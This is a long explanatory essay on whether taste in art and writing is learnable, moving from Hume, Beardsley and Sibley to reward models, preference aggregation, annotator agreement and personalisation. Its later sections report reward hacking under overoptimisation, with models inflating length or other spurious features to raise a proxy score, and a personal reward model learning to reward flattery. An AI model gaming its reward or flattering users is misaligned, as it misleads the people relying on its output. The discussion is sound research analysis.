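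Hume believed in general rules of art, but he thought people discover them by observing what has pleased in many countries and ages. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an iron key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. For Hume, a rule of art is like the key because it vindicates judges who had already noticed something others missed.

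A learner can use Hume's standard to decide whose verdicts to study, but it doesn't describe the pattern those verdicts follow. The standard also allows for personal taste. Hume observed that a reader may prefer Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and Tacitus at 50, and he saw no way to decide between such preferences.

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley proposed criteria in 1958, arguing that unity, complexity and intensity always make a work better. Other features matter through their effect on these three, so a touch of humour might make one play more intense but break the unity of another. That would also explain Sibley's poems. According to *Relevance and Generality in Aesthetic Evaluation* (1989), a dissertation on Beardsley, he located a work's value in its capacity to cause aesthetic experience. The dissertation agrees, but argues that features beyond his three can cause it too.

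Beardsley's list is very short, but it isn't a statable rule, because it relies on "unified", the first word on Sibley's list of terms that require taste. A program would need people's judgments before it could use this criterion, as with "interesting content" in Liu and Wagemans's image scorer.

The two philosophers also disagree less than they seem to. Beardsley connected some aesthetic judgments with others, while Sibley mainly argued that plain descriptions can't establish any aesthetic judgment. In a 1959 footnote, Sibley also denied that a work's merit depends on criteria such as balance, but by 1983 he accepted that qualities such as grace and wit count in a work's favour unless something else in the work reverses their effect.

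### The argument from learning

The best argument for a hidden pattern comes from ethics. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with how plain facts change moral judgments. Someone hears that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. They decide it was right when they learn that it saved a life, then judge it wrong again when they learn that many more people died as a result.

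Jackson, Pettit and Smith were arguing against moral particularists, who deny that true principles connect such facts with moral verdicts. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends the particularists but lays out the argument clearly:

1. People learn a word such as "right" from a limited number of cases.
2. They can then apply it correctly to cases they have never met.
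3. They can't have learned all those cases one by one.
4. The best explanation is that the cases share a pattern in their plain features, which people have picked up even if they can't state it.

The argument works just as well with "graceful" in place of "right". Sibley himself accepted the first two steps, since he wrote that people learn aesthetic words from examples and apply them to new and unique objects.

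The pattern can be a set of alternative features rather than one feature that every case shares. Suppose one game shares feature F1 with a second, the second shares F2 with a third, and the third shares F3 with a fourth. No feature belongs to all four, but each game has F1, F2 or F3, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith count this as something the games have in common. An obvious objection is that any collection would then have something in common, since each of the four games is trivially the first, second, third or fourth. Tsu replies on behalf of Jackson, Pettit and Smith that they mean a pattern of features, not a list of games.

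Description length makes this distinction more precise. If 1,000 games were linked in a chain like the one above, the pattern would need 999 features and be about as long as a list of the games. If three features covered all 1,000, the pattern would be short, and a learner could find it from a modest number of examples. A rule containing the word "or" can therefore be short and learnable if its features recur often enough.

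By this measure, the rule that all jade is either jadeite or nephrite is an excellent compression of how people use the word "jade", even though the two minerals differ in structure and chemistry. A stranger with tests for both minerals could use the rule to sort any number of stones. Tsu says that nobody would be interested in denying the rule, but is too quick to dismiss it as trivial.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue from what they consider a platitude, that words apply to things because of how those things are. If right actions had no factual pattern in common, they say, it would be incredible that people use the word "right" so consistently. This argument is weaker, because a bare list of verdicts can meet the same requirement. The woman might give each photograph the same verdict every time, purely because of how it looks, without any pattern connecting her verdicts on different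 photographs.

A learner's success on new cases is evidence that taste follows a pattern rather than being a list of unrelated judgments. A learner who sorts 600 of 1,000 new photographs correctly has almost certainly found a pattern, because someone guessing by coin toss would do that well less than once in a billion attempts.

### Could people learn without a pattern?

Jay Garfield, one of the critics Tsu discusses, objects that people could learn only a short, clear pattern, and that nobody has managed to state one, even for the word "game". But a learner can pick up a pattern that nobody can state, as Conwell's readouts did.

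Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, suggests instead that people compare new cases with typical examples. He draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people take longer to recognise a penguin as a bird than they do a robin. If people learn what typical birds are like, they don't need a feature that all birds share in order to recognise one.

This is a good objection to the claim that there must be a shared feature, but not to compressibility. A program could store 20 typical graceful vases and 20 typical clumsy ones, then classify each new vase by the stored example it most resembles. It would need a measure of similarity, such as distance in a neural network's feature space. Together, the 40 examples and the measure form a compact function that can classify thousands of vases. The classifications depend heavily on the measure, since a vase that resembles a graceful one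 in colour may resemble a clumsy one in outline.

Dancy also suggested that neural networks could show how people classify situations without principles. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses simple networks that classify moral cases to question this. It argues that "surveyable" standards, which are limited in length and complexity, can describe how cases resemble each other.

A third proposal, which Tsu takes from John Horty, is that people learn defaults, such as "birds fly", and set them aside for exceptions such as penguins. A default with a few exceptions is still much shorter than a list of cases. Sibley had already rejected this model for taste. An offer and an acceptance make a valid contract unless there was something like fraud or duress, so a lawyer who rules out such exceptions can conclude that the contract is valid. But being told that a statue has no angular lines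 or other unpromising features is never enough to conclude that it is graceful.

John McDowell replied that the things a moral word applies to may be shapeless, meaning that someone who could describe them only in non-moral terms might have no way to group them together. People who use the word correctly share interests, feelings and a sense of what matters, and the grouping makes sense only from that point of view. In Tsu's example, an elderly Chinese man puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner could watch this many times without seeing why it is an act of filial piety.

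The equivalent for taste would be that graceful things have nothing in common except that they strike people like us as graceful. A learner who didn't share our reactions could record every line and colour of the vases we call graceful and still be unable to tell whether the next vase was graceful.

### What a trained network adds

Neural networks closely resemble McDowell's outsider, since they receive only pixel values. Yet Conwell's readouts explained more than half of the explainable variance in average beauty ratings of images not used to fit them. A function of plain features can therefore group images roughly as people do, so beauty is not completely shapeless. The unexplained part might be shapeless, or a better network might capture it.

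This does not refute McDowell's more modest claim that there need be no pattern at the plain level, and Tsu notes that McDowell could accept one. The readouts also needed people's ratings to find their pattern, so although the pattern exists in the images, a learner needs people's responses to pick it out from countless others.

This supports Jackson, Pettit and Smith's claim that there is a pattern. It doesn't give a rule for the pattern, but the argument from learning doesn't imply that the pattern can be stated as a rule.

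One answer a defender of Sibley can give is that a trained network is in the same position as a man Sibley imagined, who has no taste but studies examples, works out generalisations and often says correctly which objects are delicate. Sibley says this man "has not seen, but guessed". A slight change in the object might make his calculations wrong at any time, and he has no more reason to choose delicate things than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places.

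The prediction about slight changes has held up well. Since 2013 researchers have known that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can change what a network recognises in it. Conwell's weights for faces were also nearly useless on the varied images. But Sibley went too far when he added that the man "might as easily have been wrong as right". Anyone can measure how often a program is right on new images, and that figure is a sound basis for confidence as long as future images come from the same source.

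The defender can also point out that Sibley was asking what justifies calling something delicate, not what predicts that people will call it delicate. He allowed that the man could conclude that an object is "very possibly delicate". Even if a network predicted people's judgments perfectly, we could not conclude that someone who disagreed with its output had misunderstood the word. This answer succeeds, but it doesn't bear on whether aesthetic judgments can be compressed, because a learner only needs to predict them.

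Sibley's claim about complexity is harder to defend. He wrote that people cannot derive from examples any principles, however complex, that will "guide us consistently and intelligibly" in new cases. Training a network does derive a very complex principle from examples, and that principle gives fairly consistent guidance. A defender of Sibley therefore has to rely on the word "intelligibly". On that reading, Sibley was right that no rule can be stated, but his argument doesn't exclude a compact function of learned features.

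The evidence also leaves Sibley's own examples largely untested, because Conwell's participants rated beauty, while Sibley was writing about the ability to notice qualities such as grace and deliberately set aside questions of liking. A fairer test would train a network on objects that good judges had called delicate or insipid, with both groups equally pale, slim and low in contrast. If the network could separate new examples, the difference would be in the plain features after all, even if no critic could describe it.

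### Do people think judgments of beauty can be correct?

Kant and Hume both thought that ordinary people treat some judgments of beauty as better than others. *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum* (Cova, Olivola and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 2,392 people from 25 populations in 19 countries. Participants described something they found very beautiful, then imagined meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all. Only 7% said that just one of the two was correct, while 41% said both were and 52% said neither was, because it makes no sense to talk about correctness here.

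The least popular answer in every region was that only one person was correct, chosen by between 4.8% of people in Europe and 22% in South and Southeast Asia. Regions differed more over the other two answers. In East Asia 54% said both people were correct, while in South America 69% said neither was. Philosophers are more inclined to believe in correct answers. In an earlier survey that Cova and colleagues cite, 41% of them called aesthetic value objective and 34.5% subjective.

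The wording may have discouraged people from answering that only one person was correct, since two people who merely say what they *find* beautiful don't contradict each other. To check, the researchers gave 214 Americans a disagreement about either a painting's beauty or whether a distant tower was round. For the painting, 13% said that only one person was correct, compared with 70% for the tower. Even for the tower, 30% rejected this answer, which suggests that the method understates how many people think only one side is correct. When another 103 people read a version with the direct statement "This painting is beautiful", 23% chose this answer, still a clear minority.

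These results are strong evidence about what people say when asked, but Kant and Hume were also describing what people do. People argue about films, trust some critics more than others and call some taste bad. Cova and colleagues accept that this behavior may reflect a tacit belief in correct answers, but they offer other explanations. For example, people may argue to change each other's attitudes, or call taste bad when it reveals a character they dislike. The survey didn't test Hume's most persuasive case. He conceded that tastes seem equal when two works are close in merit, but thought it absurd to treat them as equal when the gap is as large as the one between Ogilby and Milton.

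A learner can find a pattern without settling this dispute. A man's taste in tea could follow a simple rule without anyone thinking it correct. But people who build image scorers have to choose a target, and they usually treat the average rating as the right answer. *Correct for Whom?* (Goree, Khoo and Crandall, 2023) compares this with Kant's idea of a disinterested judgment, which all rational people would share if they set aside their personal desires. It contrasts that idea with a feminist criticism that supposedly universal standards reflect the preferences of people who already have cultural authority.

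In one study, 165 people chose which of two photographs they enjoyed more, or neither. The photographs came from AADB, one of the collections in Liu and Wagemans's study. AADB's published average scores predicted between 29% and 57.5% of a person's answers, and for 12 people they did worse than random guessing. Differences in demographics, style and content did not generally explain why the scores predicted some people's answers better than others'. The new group's own scores for the photographs correlated with the published ones at only 0.27. The correlation is low partly because most photographs appeared in only about three pairs, which made the new scores noisy. The original raters had also judged aesthetic quality, not enjoyment.

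Goree and colleagues take Kant's position to imply that average scores should fit everyone about equally well, and they conclude that the results favour the feminist criticism. The scores clearly fit some people better than others. But Kant would not have expected a survey to find agreement, since he thought that people who call something beautiful demand agreement from others, whether or not they get it.

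## What does a reward model learn when tastes differ?

AADB's average scores described some people's enjoyment of photographs much better than others'. A standard reward model has the same limitation, since it gives each output one score for everybody. It also learns from choices that show which output a person preferred, but not by how much.

Suppose 60% of people rate image A at 6 and the other 40% rate it at 1, while everyone rates image B at 4.5. A's average rating is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.0, so B has the higher average. But if people always pick the image they rate higher, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a higher score than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A developer who selects images by score would show everyone A, which 40% of people strongly dislike.

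The choices don't show the model how strongly the 40% dislike A. If they had rated A at 4.4 instead of 1, they would have made the same choices, but A's average would have been 5.36, which would have justified its lead. Collecting more choices can't help, because both situations produce the same records.

The average rating may also be the wrong target. Averaging gives a one-point difference the same weight for every person, even though some people spread their ratings widely and others keep to the middle of the scale.

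### A vote nobody announced

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't in the model's input, such as who the annotator is. The paper proves that, with hidden context, the learned scores rank outputs by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An output's Borda count is its average chance of winning against each of the other outputs. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a model that can give any output any score.

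Once training has fitted the scores to the choices, the formula predicts as many wins for each output as that output actually won. Otherwise, changing the output's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the outputs with more wins must have the higher scores.

This has an odd consequence for images A and B. Add an image C that everyone rates at 4, just below B:

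| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, about 0.31 points above A, even though nobody has changed their mind about either image and A still beats each of the others in direct comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. Here the failure favours the image with the higher average rating. But whether a developer ends up with the divisive image or the inoffensive one depends on which other images were in the collection.

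Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would win.

They also show that an output's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's own rankings. Someone who hates an image can lower its count only by ranking it below other images, so strong feelings carry less weight than they would in an average rating. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students. Most of these students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that matters a great deal to a minority. But limiting the weight of strong feelings can be useful, since it stops a few people with extreme ratings from deciding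 for everyone.

The Borda count ranks outputs in the same order as the average rating if opinions are spread around the average in the same way for every output. Pombo's pictures break that condition, because people split over the tacos but not over the bookshop. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average ratings from anonymous comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and proposes recording which choices came from the same person as a partial remedy.

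Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average satisfaction could be lost by training a model on a single score. In the worst case, the best achievable average is many times what such a model delivers. Depending on which pairs people compare, this ratio can grow exponentially with how reliably people choose what they like better, or even grow without limit. With a different method, Nash learning, the worst-case ratio stays roughly proportional to that reliability. These worst-case results don't show how much satisfaction a typical model loses.

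### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should learn a distribution of scores for each output. In one version, the model gives each output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The chance that a person prefers A to B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In another version, the model gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent an image with two camps.

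Comparing image A only with image B can't show how much opinions of A vary, but comparing it with many images can. Suppose everyone agrees about the other images, rating some at 2 and others at 5, and A wins 60% of the time against each group. No single score for A fits these results, because A would have to win more often against the images rated 2. The results fit exactly if 60% of people rate A above 5 and the rest rate it below 2.

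The bell-curve version doesn't solve the original problem. If A and B are the only images, A still gets the higher mean, because it wins more than half the time. But with enough other comparisons, a developer can at least see that A divides people.

The researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one half of the data and the less harmful one in the other, and the reward model was given no label showing which standard applied. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from the spread of scores for each response. The share was 89% with the helpfulness data alone, 77% with the harmlessness data alone and only 53% with both combined, so the method detected the conflict between the two standards without labels.

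They then scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises responses that some judgments would rate very low. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model gave the harmful response the higher score 25% of the time. The version with evenly spaced scores did so 32% of the time when it used the mean and 13% when it used the bottom 1%, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring rule rather than from learning a distribution.

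Caution makes sense for dangerous instructions but is a questionable rule for art. Applying it would mean always choosing B over A, and a gallery that did this would end up with pictures that nobody hates.

### How often do annotators agree?

In many preference datasets, only one person judged each prompt, so we can't tell how much people disagree. According to Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, this is true of HH-RLHF and PRISM, a dataset of chatbot preferences from 1,500 people. Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

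Smaller studies of stories report very different rates of agreement. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three expert annotators compared stories from a specially trained model with stories from the small model it was based on. Any two of them agreed on 77% to 85% of the pairs. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of stories, each with one from a model that reasons before it writes and one from a model that doesn't. They agreed 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The experts probably had an easier task, since training may have made one set of stories clearly better.

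These rates limit how accurate a program can be if it gives everyone the same answer. Suppose a share p of people prefer the first story in a pair. Two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the program does best by always predicting the majority's choice. With a 60/40 split, two people agree 52% of the time and the program can be right about 60% of them. If every pair in a dataset were equally divided, an agreement rate of g would give a ceiling of

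(1 + √(2g − 1))/2

In practice, some pairs divide people more than others, which lowers the ceiling, but never below g. The ceiling is therefore between 52% and 60% for the seven readers. Among the experts, it is between 77% and 87% for the two annotators who agreed least, and between 85% and 92% for the two who agreed most.

A program that knew each reader's taste could beat this ceiling if the readers' disagreement reflects taste rather than noise, and some of it apparently does. The seven readers chose the reasoning model's story between 37% and 80% of the time, averaging 55%. If they had differed only by chance, most would have fallen between about 43% and 68%, since each judged 60 pairs.

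Disagreement can also come from a badly explained task. When *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) improved its instructions for judging answers to questions about images, annotators avoided contradicting each other 75% of the time, up from 63%. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted disagreements in preference data by cause and found that most came from factors such as unclear tasks or differing tastes in style. A reward model that treats every disagreement as random error loses the information about these causes.

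Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects agreement coefficients from earlier studies. A coefficient of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. The coefficient was 0.19 for three comedians who rated the originality of 240 jokes, and 0.40 for seven joke writers who rated the funniness of 80 texts. Annotators who checked factual claims agreed more, with a coefficient of 0.68.

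### Judging prose without errors to catch

A reward model can seem good at judging writing when it only spots mistakes. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built WritingPreferenceBench, the test presented in *Beyond Correctness*, to avoid this problem. They collected responses to creative writing prompts from 20 language models and removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual problems or clear departures from the prompt. Expert annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity and style. The researchers kept a pair of similarly long responses only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better one and the scores differed by at least a point. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

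They compared reward models that output only a score with generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict:

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Score only | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Score only | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Score only | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Score only | 46.8% | 51.2% |
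| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The score-only models averaged 52.7%, while such models reach 95% on RewardBench, a test that includes factual errors and safety violations. Much of what they had learned was therefore about correctness, not quality of writing. (The English results for AceMath and Skywork-Gemma are identical in seven of eight genres, so one set may be a copying error.)

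Ying and colleagues contrast the 52.7% with 81.8% for generative models and suggest that judging style may require explicit reasoning, but 81.8% is the English result of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5. The three generative models average 64.6% across both languages, and the weakest did worse than RM-Mistral, which only outputs a score. The researchers also asked 14 general-purpose language models to choose the better text, and those that reason before answering did no better than the others. RM-R1-Qwen2.5's result still means that the ceiling for the English pairs is probably at least about 80%. However, the lengths of the preferred English texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so the model may still have picked some of the preferred texts by length rather than style.

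Newer general-purpose models did only slightly better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tried eight model configurations on a sample of the same test. The best, Qwen3-32B with reasoning, chose the annotators' preferred text 64% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so 53% of the time. Swapping the order of the two texts changed which one GPT-5.2 preferred in 46% of pairs. Each of those pairs counts as half right, so the model must have been right on only about 55% of the pairs where its preference stayed the same. Giving it a list of criteria raised its overall accuracy to 57%.

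Training on judgments of stories helps more. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents StoryRMB, a test in which a program picks the best of four stories, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best existing model scored 66.3%. A much smaller model scored 53.5% before the researchers trained it on about 100,000 pairs of stories, and 75.0% afterward. However, four language models chose most of the "best" stories and people then checked those choices, so the test may partly measure agreement with other AI systems.

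*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about what readers like because it uses votes on stories posted on Reddit. The researchers trained one model on the text and gave another only the scores for up to 144 criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud". The text model had a 0.79 chance of ranking a popular story above an unpopular one, compared with 0.665 for the criteria model, so the criteria captured 57% of the text model's improvement over guessing. The researchers estimate that removing misleading cues would lower the text model's figure to about 0.73, still above that of the criteria model.

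A program can therefore learn shared taste in stories from examples, without explicit reasoning, but written criteria capture only part of what it learns. For stories that experts had chosen for best-of lists, though, the criteria did as well as the full model. Across fields, criteria tended to miss more when more people took part in the judgment, so a magazine editor's taste may be easier to write down than a crowd's.

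### A few numbers per person

All these reward models still give every reader the same answer. A personalised reward model usually keeps a small set of shared scores and gives each person their own weights:

r_u(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_K f_K(x)

Here f₁ to f_K score output x on K dimensions of taste, and w₁ to w_K are the weights for user u. If f₁ measured plainness and f₂ vivid imagery, a reader who likes spare prose might have weights of 1 and −0.5. In practice the dimensions rarely have names. *LoRe* (2025) describes a method of this kind that learns the dimensions from many users' choices, then learns only the K weights for a new user.

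If private taste is compressible, a few dimensions and a few choices per person should improve predictions. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They split each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal departure from it, then compared predictions with and without the departures. They tried 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 dimensions for 200 people in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. Leaving out the departures changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The shared part alone predicted about 67% of choices correctly, three percentage points more than the reward model they started from.

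The researchers also tested personal weights on new users. They learned the dimensions from 140 people, then fitted weights for 60 others using 5, 10, 25 or 50 pairs from each person. The personal weights were never more accurate than the shared ones, and with five pairs they lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Personal weights didn't help with PRISM either.

The method can find private tastes that are strong enough. When the researchers planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, the method's accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. But real private tastes may be weaker than the planted ones, or depend on qualities that the starting reward model doesn't represent. That model was trained on pooled preferences, and such training can discard a feature that matters to only a few people.

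Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each preferred response as ordinary text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a program could identify the preferred response just by checking for a bracket. Fixing the bug lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

Personalisation works much better for pictures. Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026), in *Undertone*, describe every image with 390 numbers taken from existing networks. From several hundred people's ratings, their program learns the typical weights on those numbers and the ways in which people's weights tend to differ. A new person's ratings then move that person's weights away from the typical ones, mostly in directions in which other people also differ. The table gives the average rank correlation between predictions and a person's ratings of other images:

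| Ratings from the person | Photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.640 | 0.421 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.532 |
| 100 | 0.676 | 0.627 |
| 10, ignoring other people's ratings | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| 100, ignoring other people's ratings | 0.606 | 0.554 |

Without any ratings from the person, the correlation for artworks was close to 0.43, which is the ceiling in Leder's data for predicting one person's ratings of abstract art from the crowd's average. Adding the person's own ratings raised the correlation well above 0.43. Personal ratings helped less with photographs, where most people's tastes were close to the average. This fits the earlier evidence that private taste matters more for art.

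The gain from ten ratings is good evidence that private taste in art is partly compressible. Ten ratings can determine at most ten numbers about a person, and they were nearly useless without knowledge of how other people differ. The ways people depart from the crowd must therefore follow shared patterns. The number of dimensions is still uncertain. Higashi's model used four numbers per person, while Jadhav and colleagues allowed up to 218 directions and didn't test how few would be enough.

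Tastes in prose may have some of the same structure. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes each reader by how much each feature of a text helps predict that reader's preferences. The readers fell into two clusters, with most general readers in one and literature students spread across both. However, the general readers and the students came from different datasets, so differences in the texts they read may explain part of the split.

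Personalisation may have worked better for pictures partly because the picture studies used ratings, which carry more information than choices. Suppose a program needs to learn four numbers about a person, each with eight possible levels. That is 12 bits, so it needs at least 12 choices even if the person is perfectly consistent. If noise reverses 20% of the choices, each carries at most 0.28 bits and the minimum rises to 44. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes how to use fewer questions by asking about the pairs whose answers the program is least able to predict.

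People's preferences between chatbot responses also mix taste with usefulness and correctness. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the response that suits a particular user. The best general-purpose model scored below 76% in every domain, and larger models weren't reliably better.

### What personalisation can cost

A reward model trained on one person's choices may learn to favor flattery. Suppose a novelist asks for comments on a chapter and keeps choosing the response that praises it over the one that points out its faults. A personal reward model would learn to score praise higher. It would predict the novelist's choices accurately, so the accuracy figures in these studies can't reveal the problem. Asking the novelist a month later which comments improved the book might reveal it.

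Personalisation can also narrow what people see. A program that shows a reader only the poems it predicts they will like will collect choices only among those poems. If they all rhyme, the reader can't show that they like free verse, and the program gets no evidence that it should offer any.

Something similar already happens when developers collect preference data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about which chatbot responses they preferred, then compared the results with responses from 21 language models on two broad dimensions of values, such as traditional versus secular. The models' English responses matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four responses with diverse values in a single request raised that to 60%.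 A developer could similarly ask for four poems in different styles.

Even a good personal model predicts some people's tastes better than others'. Jadhav and colleagues warn that their method pulls predictions towards majority taste and works worst for people unlike anyone in the original data. A person with unusual taste therefore has to supply more ratings to get equally good predictions. Those ratings form a taste profile, and someone has to store and protect that personal data.

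## How do popular theories of quality become false targets?

A reward model can misjudge quality even when everyone shares the same tastes. It learns from judgments of whole images or texts, which have many features besides their quality, and it may score one of those features instead. A spurious target is a feature that the model scores highly even though it isn't what people wanted. Some spurious targets begin as folk-theory features, such as the golden section or the rule of thirds, which people cite as reasons for quality whether or not these features affect their judgments.

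Suppose a company wants a program that writes good short stories, and it pays people to compare drafts. An editor who believes that good prose is full of metaphors puts this into the raters' guidelines. The raters also favour longer drafts without realising it. Most of the best drafts happen to be in the present tense, so the reward model gives points for that too, although no rater cares about tense.

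The finished reward model gives points for metaphors, length and the present tense in the same way, but the company would have to correct each error differently. Rewriting the guidelines might remove the bonus for metaphors. The bonus for length would remain unless raters compared drafts of equal length or the company adjusted the scores. To remove the bonus for the present tense, the company would need more good drafts in the past tense and more bad ones in the present.

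### How optimisation enlarges a small error

These errors may do little harm while the reward model only ranks ordinary drafts. They become harmful when a developer optimises the score, either by training a program to raise it or by generating many outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one. Suppose the drafts in the collection range from 100 to 300 words, and their average rating rises steadily with length from 5 to 7. A reward model that adds one point per 100 words fits these averages exactly, but it also predicts a rating of 12 for an 800-word draft that readers might find unbearable.

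During training, the program tries variations and moves towards whatever raises the score, so its drafts grow well beyond 300 words. Learning theory's guarantees don't cover drafts so unlike the rated ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimise it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023, first released in 2022). Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against the proxy and scored those answers with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell.

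*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for this curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, and d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far training has moved the model's answers from its original ones. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and how much data it learned from. R peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times as far, even if the proxy's score is still rising.

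Penalising the model for moving away from its original answers does not seem to prevent this. In a summary of their study, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues report that such a penalty did not change the model's gold score at a given distance from those answers. The same curve appears in the 2024 paper for methods that train a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of a gold score. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

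### Beliefs written into the score

Some image scorers have a theory of quality built in. *VisionReward* (2024) describes one that answers a series of yes-or-no questions about an image and adds up the answers, using weights learned from people's preferences. But the developers chose the questions, and their labelling guidelines describe what counts as bad lighting, bad colour and so on. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that this scorer overemphasises brightness, positive emotion and a prominent main subject, and so may penalise deliberately dark, sad or abstract pictures.

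Guo and colleagues turned the guidelines' descriptions of bad images into requests. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for two to four "bad" qualities, such as blur or a chaotic composition. Ten image generators then made one picture from each version. Another AI model, whose verdicts agreed well with people's, judged which picture in each pair better fitted the rewritten caption. The researchers gave several scorers the same choice.

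BLIP and CLIP, which were trained to match images with text and not on preferences, chose correctly 96.5% and 91.3% of the time. The reward models trained on people's preferences all did worse, from 85.1% for PickScore to 38.1% for HPSv3. The deliberately unattractive picture was the right answer in most pairs, so a scorer that favored ugly pictures would also have done well. But a measure that allows for this still gives BLIP 0.888 and HPSv3 0.385, where 0.5 is chance. Several of the reward models started out as copies of BLIP or CLIP, so they could probably interpret the captions.

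HPSv3 had the same problem with emotions. The researchers' conference poster, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Artistic Expression* (2026), describes a test on faces edited to show different emotions. When the caption specified anger, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher 81% of the time.

These scorers did not learn from VisionReward's guidelines, so their errors must have another source. For HPSv2.1, which chose correctly only 56.5% of the time, that source may be another written instruction. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the people who ranked images for HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, put image quality ahead of how well an image matched its caption. A reward model that follows this rule will score an attractive image that doesn't match its caption above a less attractive one that does.

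Guo and colleagues also scored famous paintings. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, while polished AI-generated images can reach 10 to 15. This is weaker evidence, because HPSv3 was trained mainly on photographs and AI-generated images, so paintings may score poorly just because they differ from its training data. Guo and colleagues reply that a low score steers image generators away from a style whatever the reason for the score, which is true if developers use the score for training.

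Optimisation seems to have this effect on some generators. When a caption asked for bad qualities, the HPSv3 score of Flux Dev's pictures fell by 3.2 points, but the score fell by only 1.1 points for DanceFlux, a version trained further on scores from HPSv2.1 and CLIP. About 64% of the time, DanceFlux's picture fitted the request no better than the picture it had made from the ordinary caption. Preference training does not always have this effect, since a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore followed the requests about as often as the original.

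### When the rubric is the reward

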